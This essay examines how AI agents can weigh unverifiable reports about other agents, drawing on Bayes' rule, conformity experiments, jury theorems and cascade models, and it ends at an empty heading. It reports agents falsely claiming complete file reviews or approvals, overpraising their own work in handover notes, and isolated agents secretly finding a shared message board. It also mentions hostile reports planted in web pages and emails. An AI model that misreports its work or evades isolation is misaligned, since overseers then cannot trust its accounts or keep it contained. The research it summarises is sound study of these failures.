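# How AI agents should treat unverifiable claims about what other agents do

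## Background: reports about other agents and how to weigh them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Most agents today are language models with tools. An agent works for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. Agents also increasingly work alongside other agents and read claims about what those agents have done. An agent's peer is another agent that has no authority over it, and a peer report is a claim about what a peer did, believes or had permission to do. An agent often cannot check a peer report but must still decide whether to believe it and whether to act on it.

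### How agents hear about one another

Some of the channels exist by design. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes two arrangements. A main agent can start subagents, which do a piece of work and return the result, or it can run a team whose members share a task list and message each other directly. On long jobs, agents may also rely on handover notes. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so developers sometimes clear its memory partway through and have a fresh agent continue from a note. Anthropic's engineers explain that the note must contain enough for the next agent to pick up the work. That agent may never learn what the note omits or gets wrong. The same engineers found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human can see that it is mediocre, so a handover note may overstate the quality of the work.

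Other channels appear without anyone planning them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation found a way to share a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A peer report can also reach an agent in a prompt typed by a user, or in a web page or email the agent reads during its task, and an attacker can write such a report as easily as a colleague can.

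Agents often run on separate machines with separate files, which makes it hard for them to check each other's reports. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own container, documents and credentials, and agents could share only messages. In one run, an agent responsible for contract terms reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no approval record at the designated path. Many agents have no such place to check, and those that do may not use it. In another run, a lead agent accepted website text quoted by a peer and filed its work citing four outlets and "zero contradictions" without opening any of them. The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test a peer's factual claim. They relied heavily on automated tagging, so they may have missed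 a few checks, and they make no claim about how often each kind of failure occurs.

A secure channel does not ensure that an agent's report is true. Digital signatures show who sent a message, but Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, points out that the sender is the party in doubt. The signature will be genuine even if hostile text steered the sending agent or the agent reported a failed command as a success.

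### Three questions in one message

Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare a financial summary and tells it to stay out of one folder. Halfway through the job, the agent receives a message that its two teammates have opened that folder. It cannot see their logs, so it has to decide how much weight to give the message.

The agent might first ask whether the teammates actually opened the folder. It could answer this from a log that the teammates could not edit.

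Even if the teammates did open the folder, the log is much less help in judging whether opening it is correct or useful, for instance because the folder holds figures that the summary needs. The teammates may have had a different task, made a mistake, or found nothing inside.

Whether an agent has permission to act is a separate question, which depends on what the principal has told that particular agent. Its teammates may have a permission that it lacks. In Ghosh's running example, a person named Alice approves refunds of up to $200 on one order, for one hour, and the agent that receives this approval may not pass it on. Another agent that sees the refund go through does not learn whether it may issue one itself. Permissions also expire, and Shekkizhar and colleagues list acting on a lapsed approval among the failures in their runs.

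None of the three answers determines the others. The teammates may have opened the folder and found the right figures while the ban on the first agent still stands. Or the message may be false, and the principal may have lifted the ban for an unrelated reason. Ghosh's protocol for messages between agents similarly treats "the tests passed" and "a person approved this refund" as different types of claim. Each needs its own records, written by someone other than the agent making the claim. When the only support is the agent's own word, the protocol marks the claim "unproven" rather than "failed". "Unproven" suits most peer reports, because an agent that cannot confirm a message about its teammates has no reason to treat it as a lie.

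### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on the middle category. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, that is, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, or P(E given H) divided by P(E given not-H), where E is the evidence and H is the claim.

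Suppose that before the message arrives, the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its teammates have opened the folder, or prior odds of 1 to 4. It estimates that such a message would reach it 60% of the time if they had opened the folder and 20% of the time if they had not, since people and agents make mistakes and somebody may want the folder opened. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. The posterior odds are therefore 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, so the claim is still more likely false than true even though the message more than doubled the agent's confidence in it.

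How much a report should change an agent's belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the sender would write the message if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would write it if the claim were false. If the sender would write the same message in either case, the ratio is 1 and the message should not change the agent's belief, however confident or detailed it is.

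For one kind of claim, the ratio can be estimated from published figures. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each agent's final response with the record of what it had read. The jobs were feasible, and all the files fitted into the models' memory, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading: the agent either explicitly claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention that the review was incomplete (27.5%).

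Before reading the response, the odds that an agent touched every file are 366 runs to 774, a probability of 32%. If we generously assume that every agent that touched every file says so, the claim "I reviewed everything" has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.528, or about 1.9. By Bayes' rule, the claim raises the probability to 47%. The ratio is lower if some of the thorough agents say nothing about their coverage. These agents were describing their own work on a single type of task, so the figure does not carry over directly to a message about a folder, but it suggests that an agent's plain statement about what it has done can be quite weak evidence. The false claims also hid real failures, since agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

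The same message can have different likelihood ratios for different claims. A report that a teammate opened a folder is good evidence that the folder contains something useful if the teammate opens folders only when it needs them. If the teammate opens every folder within reach, the report is no evidence of this, even if the agent is certain that the teammate opened the folder. An agent may multiply the ratios of two reports only if neither depends on the other. If the second teammate opened the folder because the first one had, its action adds little. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, each agent rationally ignores its own evidence and copies the agents before it, so later actions add no information.

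An agent can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the principal has lifted the ban, but the rule doesn't determine whether a probability of permission is enough to act on.

### Evidence and the wish to fit in

So far the message has mattered only as evidence about the world. People also follow others because going along brings approval or a sense of solidarity, and refusing brings the opposite. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), called this normative influence, an influence to meet another's positive expectations. They distinguished it from informational influence, an influence to accept what another person says as evidence about reality. If the message about the folder adds that the agent is holding up the whole team, that addition is normative pressure and has no bearing on whether the teammates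 opened the folder, whether the folder is useful, or whether the agent may look inside.

The psychologist Solomon Asch's line experiment is the classic demonstration that people yield to a group, though it doesn't by itself show why. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male college students who sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. The wrong lines were off by three quarters of an inch or more, and people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. All but one of the students in each group were working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer, and the real subject, who sat next to last, heard nearly all of them before his turn. The 123 subjects gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials.

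Individual subjects varied widely. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), the fuller account, reports that 24% never made an error, while 27% went with the majority on eight or more of the twelve trials. Subjects erred on 3.6% of trials against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but larger majorities, of up to fifteen, added little. When one partner answered truthfully, subjects made a quarter as many errors. Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards. Some who yielded had concluded that they were wrong and the others right, while some had not wanted to spoil the results. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, which was a good reason to discount their answers, but went along anyway.

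Later replications have found the same effect. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. They also cite an earlier review of 44 strict replications, which had an average error rate of 25%.

Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's set-up to separate the two influences. Their subjects faced 24 trials in which the majority was wrong. Those who sat face to face with three confederates made 7.08 errors on average. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and saw the supposed answers of three other people as lights on a panel. They averaged 5.92 errors. The partitions removed most of the social pressure, but people still erred far more than they would have alone, which suggests that they were treating the lights as evidence. In a third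 version, the subjects were just as anonymous, but the experimenters told them that they formed a group and that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. The average rose to 12.47 errors, about twice as many as in the anonymous version without a prize, even though each mistake now hurt the whole group's chances.

The split is less clean than these averages make it look. Many of the subjects behind partitions did not realise that they were anonymous, so they probably still felt some social pressure. Subjects might also have thought that teammates with a prize at stake were more careful witnesses, in which case part of the jump to 12.47 errors would be informational. Deutsch and Gerard assumed that it was not, because the others appeared equally able and motivated in both versions. A finding about commitment is easier to interpret. Anonymous subjects who wrote their own answer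 on a sheet of paper before seeing the others' answers made an average of only 1.37 errors.

Conformity is a shift towards a group's answer or conduct, whether or not the evidence warrants it, so observing conformity is not enough to identify its cause. The same is true in language models, which researchers have now tested with versions of Asch's experiment. A model that changes its answer after reading five other answers may be treating them as evidence, correctly or not, or it may have picked up a habit of agreeing.

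### Four views

People disagree about how an agent should weigh such reports. On one view, what peers do is evidence like any other, so an agent that ignores the message about its teammates loses information. A second view accepts this but holds that an agent should heavily discount agreement among agents, because they copy one another and often share the same training, so ten of them may know no more than one. On a third view, a report that takes no effort to send and that nobody can check is worth little, since the sender could have written it whether or not it was true. The fourth view is that only the principal can lift the ban, even if the teammates did open the folder and were right to do so.

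## The view that peers' behaviour is evidence an agent should use

An agent's peers often know things that it doesn't. They may have read other files, run other tests or spent longer on the problem, and what they do or report reflects some of that knowledge. This is the basic case for deference, which means acting on what others do or say when it conflicts with the agent's own evidence, called its private signal. Under some conditions, Bayes' rule requires an agent to defer even to peers who are each less reliable than it is.

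### When peers outweigh an agent's own evidence

Suppose the agent preparing the financial summary finds two versions of a revenue spreadsheet, A and B, and must choose the correct one. Before any checks, each is equally likely to be correct. The agent's own check, which is right 90% of the time, indicates A. Several teammates ran their own checks, each right 70% of the time, and all report that B is correct.

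A check with accuracy p points to B with probability p if B is correct and with probability 1 − p if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is p/(1 − p). Each teammate's report therefore multiplies the odds on B by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, while the agent's own check multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the checks are independent, so that one teammate's mistake makes another's no more likely, the ratios multiply. An agent with accuracy q that faces n peers of accuracy p, all of whom disagree with it, should follow them when

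(p/(1 − p))^n > q/(1 − q)

Two teammates' reports have a combined likelihood ratio of about 5.4, less than the 9 needed to favour B, so A is still more likely, at 62%. A third report raises the ratio to 12.7 and makes B more likely, at 59%.

The same reasoning covers groups whose members differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that when judgments are independent and the two options start out equally likely, the most accurate procedure is a weighted vote in which each member's weight is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the member is right. A member's weight therefore depends only on that member's accuracy, not on the size or ability of the rest of the group. In base-10 logarithms, a member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.954, and one who is right 70% of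 the time gets 0.368. Two of the weaker members have a combined weight of 0.736, too little to outvote the stronger one, but three have 1.104, which is enough, as in the spreadsheet example.

Even poor judges can make a group more accurate if it weights their votes correctly. Shapley and Grofman consider five members, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the two strong members decide alone. The group reaches 92.7% with weights that let the two strong members decide when they agree, and the majority of the three weak members decide when they don't.

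The weights also show what to do when peers disagree with each other. If all are equally accurate, opposing reports cancel and only the margin counts, so eleven teammates who split seven to four for B provide as much evidence for B as three who all favour it.

Both numbers in the rule are easy to get wrong. The peer's accuracy p has to describe the report as it reaches the agent, including the chance that the report is false. The claims of complete review that Smyth and colleagues studied had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.9, and four independent reports of that strength would be needed to outweigh a check that is right 90% of the time. The agent's own accuracy q has to describe this particular question. If the agent has compared both spreadsheets with the bank statements and would be right 99.9% of the time after doing so, it should give way only when at least nine teammates disagree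 with it.

### How sure an agent must be before it acts

The rule so far identifies the more probable answer. Acting on that answer may still be a bad idea if a mistake would be expensive. Let G be the gain from acting if the answer is right, L the loss from acting if it is wrong, and P the probability that it is right, and count doing nothing as zero. Acting is worth it on average when P × G is greater than (1 − P) × L, which rearranges to

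P > L/(L + G)

Suppose the agent wants to delete the spreadsheet it thinks is wrong, and deleting the correct one would do 99 times as much harm as deleting the wrong one would do good. It needs to be more than 99% sure. If it has no check of its own and starts from even odds, five independent reports in favour, each 70% reliable, raise the odds to 69 to 1, or 98.6%, so it should leave the files alone. A sixth raises them to 161 to 1, or 99.4%, which is enough. If its own check, which is 90% reliable, points the other way, the reports together must favour deletion by more than 891 to 1 (9 × 99). Eight reports give only 879 to 1, so it needs nine.

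When a mistake would do little harm, the same formula supports acting on weak reports. Suppose the agent could draft the summary from version B in a minute, and would gain four times as much if B is correct as it would lose if B is wrong. It should then try the draft if the probability of B is above 20%. If its own check, which is 90% reliable, favours A and a single teammate, who is 70% reliable, favours B, the agent should put the probability of B at 20.6%. It should therefore try the draft while still believing that A is correct. An agent can use peer reports in this way, as leads on what to try or look at next, without believing them.

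### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a group dates from 1785 and is due to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. His jury theorem concerns an odd number of voters, N, who choose between two options by simple majority. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then the sum, for every h from (N + 1)/2 up to N, of

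(N choose h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h)

where "N choose h" is the number of ways to pick the h voters who are right. If p is above one half, this probability rises as voters join and approaches certainty. With p = 0.7, a single voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three 78% and a majority of eleven 92%. With p below one half, the theorem runs in reverse, and a majority of eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time is right only about 25% of the time.

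A figure like 92% averages over every way the vote could split, so it can mislead an agent that knows the actual count. If eleven voters at 0.7 divide six to five, the majority has a 70% chance of being right, the same as a single voter. If they are unanimous, the odds that they are right are more than 11,000 to 1. An agent that learns only that "most of the team" favours B therefore has much weaker evidence than one that learns the whole team does.

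The theorem's premises of independence and equal competence are demanding. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) notes that even voters who never communicate may not be independent, because they may share the same evidence or way of thinking. It also notes that if each new voter is much less competent than those already present, the majority of a larger group can be less reliable than that of a smaller one, even when every voter is right more than half the time. Weighting votes by competence avoids this second problem, but only if the group knows its members' competence.

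The assumption that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong is hardest to defend for a particular question. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a trial in which an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Jurors who are usually right will mostly get this case wrong, and adding more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely. They therefore use a weaker assumption, which lets the probability of being right vary between problems, so long as it is, for example, 0.7 at least as often as 0.3. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty. This version seems right for AI agents, which also meet misleading files and trick questions, and it still supports most of the case for deference. The theorem also extends to more than two options if each voter is more likely to choose the correct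 one than any particular wrong one.

### Trusting a report without a track record

All of this requires a value for p, and an agent that has never been able to check a peer's reports has nothing to estimate it from. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a hearer in that position may believe. One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces to David Hume in the eighteenth century, is that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that those reasons can't themselves rest on what other people have said. The opposing answer goes back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, and its modern defenders include C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge. They hold that a hearer has a right to believe what a speaker says unless there is good reason to think the statement is false or the speaker unreliable.

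The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Hume himself thought that no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Coady objects that Hume's standard would leave us with very little of what we learn from others. To confirm that Alice tells the truth I may have to ask Bill, and to confirm that Bill does I may have to ask Carly, so I either go round in a circle or never finish. Nobody has time to check more than a small part of what they have heard about history or medicine. Hume's defenders reply that a presumptive right to believe what we are told would license gullibility. It would entitle a reader to believe an unknown blogger's claim just because the reader knows nothing against the blogger.

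Many of Hume's followers now ask only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject. An agent with access to logs could sometimes provide such reasons by checking a teammate's earlier reports against the logs. An agent that begins each job with an empty memory can't do this, and is more like a traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel. Most people think the traveller is entitled to believe the answer, and critics of Hume use this case to argue against him.

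Reid's side would start an unknown peer at an accuracy well above one half, while Hume's side would start it at one half, where its report has no weight, until a record raises it. Reid's reason for generosity was that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy. That reason applies to AI agents only so far as training has given them similar dispositions. Both sides agree that known unreliability removes the entitlement to trust a peer, and the high rate of false claims of complete review is evidence of such unreliability for one common type of report. For other types, a starting value modestly above one half seems defensible. With p = 0.6, the agent with the 90% check would need six peers to agree against it before it changed its mind.

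### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have a related debate about peers in a stricter sense, meaning people as likely as oneself to be right about the question. In David Christensen's standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on disagreement, five friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. Christensen works out that each share is $43, while a friend with an equally good record at mental arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks he should then be about equally confident in the two answers. This is the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga also defends. The deference rule gives the same result, because the odds are exactly even when a single, equally accurate peer disagrees.

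The view requires that any reason for discounting the friend's answer be independent of the disagreement. Christensen may point out that she has been drinking or that he checked his sum twice, but he may not argue that the answer is $43 and so she must have slipped. Elga's argument for the view shows where such reasoning would lead. If you were 70% confident in every disagreement with an equal that you were right, then after a hundred disagreements you would conclude that you had been right in about seventy and were clearly the better judge, without having checked any answer against anything outside your own opinion.

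Peter van Inwagen objects that each person has insights or evidence that they cannot pass on to the other, so the other's disagreement need not reveal a mistake. Richard Feldman replies that the other person has private evidence too. If I seem to see the dean standing on the lawn and you, with equally good eyes, see nobody, we both have private evidence and should both become less sure. Alvin Plantinga holds that a person can do no better than believe what still seems true after hearing the objection. Defenders of the total evidence view add that the original evidence still counts, so in the restaurant case the friend who did the sum correctly has more than her own opinion to support her answer. Even so, neither friend can tell from the disagreement alone which of them was correct. It is sensible for them to do the sum again, and an agent that can easily redo its work should do the same.

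Two further objections concern the equal-weight view as a general rule. Weatherson points out that the view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject, so anyone who accepts it seems bound to lose confidence in it. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, find that the obvious ways of stating the view precisely within Bayesian theory don't work, and that the ways that do work are not necessarily attractive. Both objections are difficulties for the philosophical theory, but they matter less for the deference rule, which doesn't assume that everyone's opinion deserves the same weight and only combines accuracies that someone has already estimated.

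In the philosophers' examples, unlike in most teamwork, both friends have also seen the same bill. If two judges who have read the same file are each 70% confident in an answer, the second opinion mainly confirms that the first judge read the file properly, and 70% may remain about right. If they started from even odds and each reached 70% from independent evidence, their combined evidence justifies 84%. Agents on a team often have different evidence, so an agent may have more to learn from a teammate's report than Christensen has from his friend's.

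An agent often doesn't know whether an unfamiliar peer is better or worse placed than itself. The encyclopedia's entry suggests treating that case like a disagreement between equals. But it also distinguishes being equally likely to be right in general from being equally likely to be right once a disagreement has come to light. A person who is very confident of something may think a friend just as likely to judge it correctly, and still think the friend has probably made a mistake if the friend denies it. As with q earlier, strong evidence on the question at hand can justify an agent in holding out against a peer with an equally good record.

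### Do people follow others too seldom?

Advice to defer more is useful only if decision makers currently defer too little. Economists have tested whether people do in cascade experiments. Each participant receives a private signal about which of two states is true, sees what earlier participants chose, and earns money for guessing correctly. Weizsäcker (2010) combined 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*. The data comprise 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, as quoted by Hanson in *The Wisdom Of Others*.

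Weizsäcker examined situations in which participants would have done better to follow others against their own signal, judging by how often each choice had succeeded. Participants chose wrongly in most of these situations. The average participant abandoned a private signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified doing so. The working-paper version puts participants' earnings in these situations at 53% of the maximum possible, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random. The economist Hanson suggests that pride may explain some of this, since copying others shows a lack of confidence in one's own information and judgment.

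Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argue that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated how often people fail to follow others when they should. The experimenters had told participants how accurate the signals were, but Weizsäcker estimated that accuracy from the results. In a small experiment, signals can happen to be wrong unusually often, and a participant who sensibly trusted one then appears to have made an error. In four of the experimental treatments, the estimates even implied that the first participant, who had nobody to follow, should have gone against the signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tested the method on simulated players who understood the game and chose well most of the time. These players followed others in 88% of the cases where that was right, but Weizsäcker's method put the figure at only 61%.

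Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true accuracies, on a data set that overlapped with the original by about 95%. When people should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 44% Weizsäcker had reported, and earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid. When they should have trusted their own signal, they earned 93%. People began to follow others once the probability that their own signal was wrong reached 0.61, or odds of about 1.6 to 1, compared with Weizsäcker's 0.68. The bias towards one's own signal remained after the correction, but it was modest and cost people little money. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 observations, the same three economists found hardly any bias.

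These experiments may also make it easier to detect people imitating too little than imitating too much. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, observe that following the crowd is the right choice in most rounds of a standard cascade experiment, so a participant who does it out of habit looks rational. They cite four more recent experiments that made excessive imitation possible, and all four found it. In their own experiment, participants in groups of nine chose between seeing a new private signal, which was right 70% of the time, and seeing what the others had guessed in the previous period. About 63% picked the better source more than three quarters of the time. Another 19% relied too much on private signals and 17% relied too much on other people, so a general instruction to defer more would have helped the first group but harmed the second, which was nearly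 as large.

All the participants in these studies were people, and they knew how accurate everyone's signals were. An agent reading a peer's message usually has to guess how accurate the peer's information is. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, as in agents' work, the world can change after a report. If nine people each have a signal that is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time about the period in which they guessed. If there is a 10% chance that the true state has since switched, following the majority is right 82% of the time, which is still better than a fresh 70% signal. If the chance of a switch is 40%, following the majority is right only 58% of the time, and the agent should look for itself. A teammate's hour-old report on a spreadsheet that nobody else is editing is like the first case, and the same report on a shared file that several agents keep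 changing is closer to the second.

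## The view that agreement should be discounted because agents copy one another

The rule for following peers assumes that their mistakes are independent, but the mistakes of agents that work together often aren't. These agents can see and copy what others have done, and many run on the same model, so they may make the same mistake without any contact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat these as separate group failures, which they call "conformity bias" and "monoculture collapse" respectively. In both cases, an agent that hears from ten peers has less evidence than ten independent reports would provide, and sometimes hardly more than one would.

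### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the best-known model of copying. Individuals decide in turn between two options that start out equally likely to be right. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p and sees what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. Anyone whose evidence is exactly balanced tosses a coin. The choice between the two versions of the revenue spreadsheet fits this model if the teammates pick one after another, each after running its own check.

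The first agent has only its own check, so it picks the version that the check favours. The second agent can work out the first agent's result from that choice. It makes the same choice if its own check agrees, and tosses a coin if its check disagrees, because the two results then cancel.

Suppose the first two agents have both chosen B, and the third agent's check favours A. With p = 0.7, the first agent's choice multiplies the odds on B by 2.33, which exactly cancels the third agent's own result. The second agent's choice is weaker evidence, because it might have come from a coin toss. When the first agent picks B, the second also picks B 85% of the time if B is correct and 65% of the time if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 1.31. This makes B 57% likely, so the third agent picks B against its own check.

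The third agent would also have picked B if its check had favoured B, so later agents can learn nothing about its check from its choice. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. This pattern, in which each agent sensibly ignores its own evidence, is called an information cascade. If the first two agents choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

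The chance that a cascade settles on the wrong version follows from what the first pair can do. Both choose wrongly if the first agent's check is wrong and the second agent's check is either wrong too or right but overruled by the coin, which has probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. Both choose correctly with probability p(1 + p)/2. They split with probability p(1 − p), and then the next pair faces the same situation. Since a split only postpones the outcome, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade is the first of these probabilities divided by the chance that a pair does not split:

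(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If each agent's private signal is correct with probability p = 0.7, the chance of a cascade on the wrong answer is about 25%, however many agents follow. At p = 0.6 it is about 37%. Splits between agents rarely delay a cascade for long. Even when signals are barely better than chance, fewer than one sequence in a thousand reaches ten agents without a cascade.

| Accuracy of each check | One agent alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of eleven independent agents is wrong |
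|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

When checks are right 70% of the time, the thousandth agent in line does only five percentage points better than it would alone. The other agents' checks contained nearly all the information needed to find the correct file, but almost none of it reached anyone else.

In the model, a long run of identical choices is much weaker evidence when each agent can see the earlier choices. Ten independent checks of this accuracy that all favour B would multiply the odds on B by nearly 4,800. If ten agents choose B one after another, each seeing the choices before its own, the run multiplies the odds by only 3.05, the same as the first two choices alone. A check that is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the agent with that check should keep its own answer against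 a cascade of any length, though it should give way to three independent teammates.

A group of agents that copy one another can be right more often when its first agent is slightly less accurate. Suppose the first agent's check is right 71% of the time and each later agent's check is right 70% of the time. The second agent copies the first, as does everyone after it, so the whole group is right 71% of the time. If the first check is right only 69% of the time, the second agent trusts its own result instead. Its choice then gives later agents new information, and the choice they eventually all copy is right about 80% of the time.

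Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion the same year in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). In his model, people choose from a continuous range of options rather than two, and they too end up copying others instead of using their own information. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the mistakes in this model come from an unusual assumption that only one option is rewarded and a near miss is worth nothing. Citing work by Lee, they note that with a continuous range and more ordinary rewards, people usually converge on the right action, because a finely graded choice reveals much more about the chooser's evidence than a choice between two options.

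### When a wrong cascade lasts

Mistakes can be permanent in the two-option model because everyone's evidence has the same limited strength. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) examines signals that vary in strength. It shows that a wrong herd may last forever if there is a limit on how strong a private signal can be, but that without a limit, somebody eventually gets evidence strong enough to overrule any herd, and the group's beliefs settle on the truth. Whether a team of agents corrects a mistake therefore depends on whether any of them will ever look at nearly conclusive evidence, such as the bank statements behind the spreadsheet. If every agent runs the same quick check, adding more agents will not correct the mistake.

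Learning also depends on whose choices each individual sees. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) models individuals who each see only some of the earlier choices. Even with signals of unlimited strength, learning fails if a small early group remains the only source for too many later individuals. With signals of limited strength, groups in which everyone sees all earlier choices can settle on the wrong one, but some arrangements still lead to the truth because they keep adding individuals who see few earlier choices and so act on their own evidence. A shared channel that every agent reads before starting work is close to the arrangement most prone to cascades.

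Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. The third agent in the example was only 57% confident in B, and a thousandth agent whose check favours A would be no more confident. Suppose someone publishes a test result that favours A and is right 60% of the time. Any agent whose own check also favours A will then choose A, so choices start to carry information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, when signals are right 75% of the time and no public evidence is released, 81% of groups are in the correct cascade by the thousandth individual. The figure rises to 86% with an average of one release per thousand individuals, and to 98% with ten.

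A noisy public report released before the first decision can leave some individuals worse off, because it changes what others can infer about private signals from the early choices. Once a cascade has begun, choices no longer reveal anything about those signals, so this harm disappears and everyone gains from new public evidence.

### Cascades among people

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, produced cascades in an experiment. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b". The experimenters rolled a die to choose an urn. Participants, in groups of six, each drew one ball in private and then announced a guess about the urn, in random order, after hearing the earlier guesses. A correct guess earned $2. A single ball pointed to the correct urn two thirds of the time. In 56 rounds of this version, the early guesses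 favored one urn strongly enough that later participants should have ignored a ball that pointed to the other. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, and some settled on the wrong urn.

This supports the prediction that people will give up their own evidence when earlier choices outweigh it. It is weaker evidence that they do so by calculation. Duffy and colleagues observed that a habit of following the crowd would lead to the same choices in most rounds of such an experiment.

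People's reluctance to follow others also makes their agreement more informative than the model implies. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that people began to follow others once the probability that their own signal was wrong reached about 0.61. The third agent in the spreadsheet example puts that probability at 0.57, so a typical person in its place would go with their own check. An AI agent using Bayes' rule would defer as soon as its own signal was more likely wrong than right. It would be right slightly more often than the person, but its choice would not give others the information that the person's would. Whether groups of language models behave this way in cascade experiments is a separate empirical question.

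### Counting the same evidence twice

Agents in a cascade understand that most of the choices they see are copies, but *Naïve herding in rich-information settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies people who believe that each earlier person acted only on private information.

Suppose that agents report their total confidence instead of just a choice, and count each check as one unit of evidence for one spreadsheet or the other. The first agent reports one unit for B. The second agent's check also favours B, so it reports two. The third agent should add its own unit to the latest total and report three. If it assumes that each report covers only the sender's own findings, it adds its unit to both earlier reports and gets four. If later agents do the same, the fourth reports eight units and the tenth reports 512, from only ten checks. Half of that total comes from the first agent's check and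 a quarter from the second's.

If the first two checks are wrong and the next eight are right, the evidence favours the correct spreadsheet by about 160 to 1, but the tenth agent counts 256 units in favour of the wrong one. When the first check is wrong, all nine others have to be right for the tenth agent to reach even odds. If each check is right 70% of the time, the tenth agent would be wrong in about 29% of groups, nearly as often as if it had worked alone, but usually with far more confidence.

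Careful agents with the same graded reports would approach certainty about the right answer as the group grew. Eyster and Rabin prove that naive agents can herd on the wrong answer even with information this rich, and that observing others can leave them worse off on average. The harm comes largely from misplaced confidence. Suppose an agent must be 99% sure before it deletes a file. The two-option cascade justifies only 75% confidence, so a careful agent would never delete a file on that basis, but an agent that counts every copy as fresh evidence would soon pass 99%.

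A rational reader may even have to count a report against its own conclusion. Suppose one agent reports a finding, two others each read it and add a finding of their own, and a fourth reads all three reports. The second and third reports both include the first finding, so if the fourth agent adds them together, it counts that finding twice and must subtract it once. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe a later result by Eyster and Rabin showing that such cases are common and that in virtually all settings a rational observer should imitate only to a limited degree. They also think it unrealistic to expect people to discount so fully. The calculation is easy for an AI agent that knows who read what, but a message containing only "three of us agree" doesn't include that information.

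### Copies of one model

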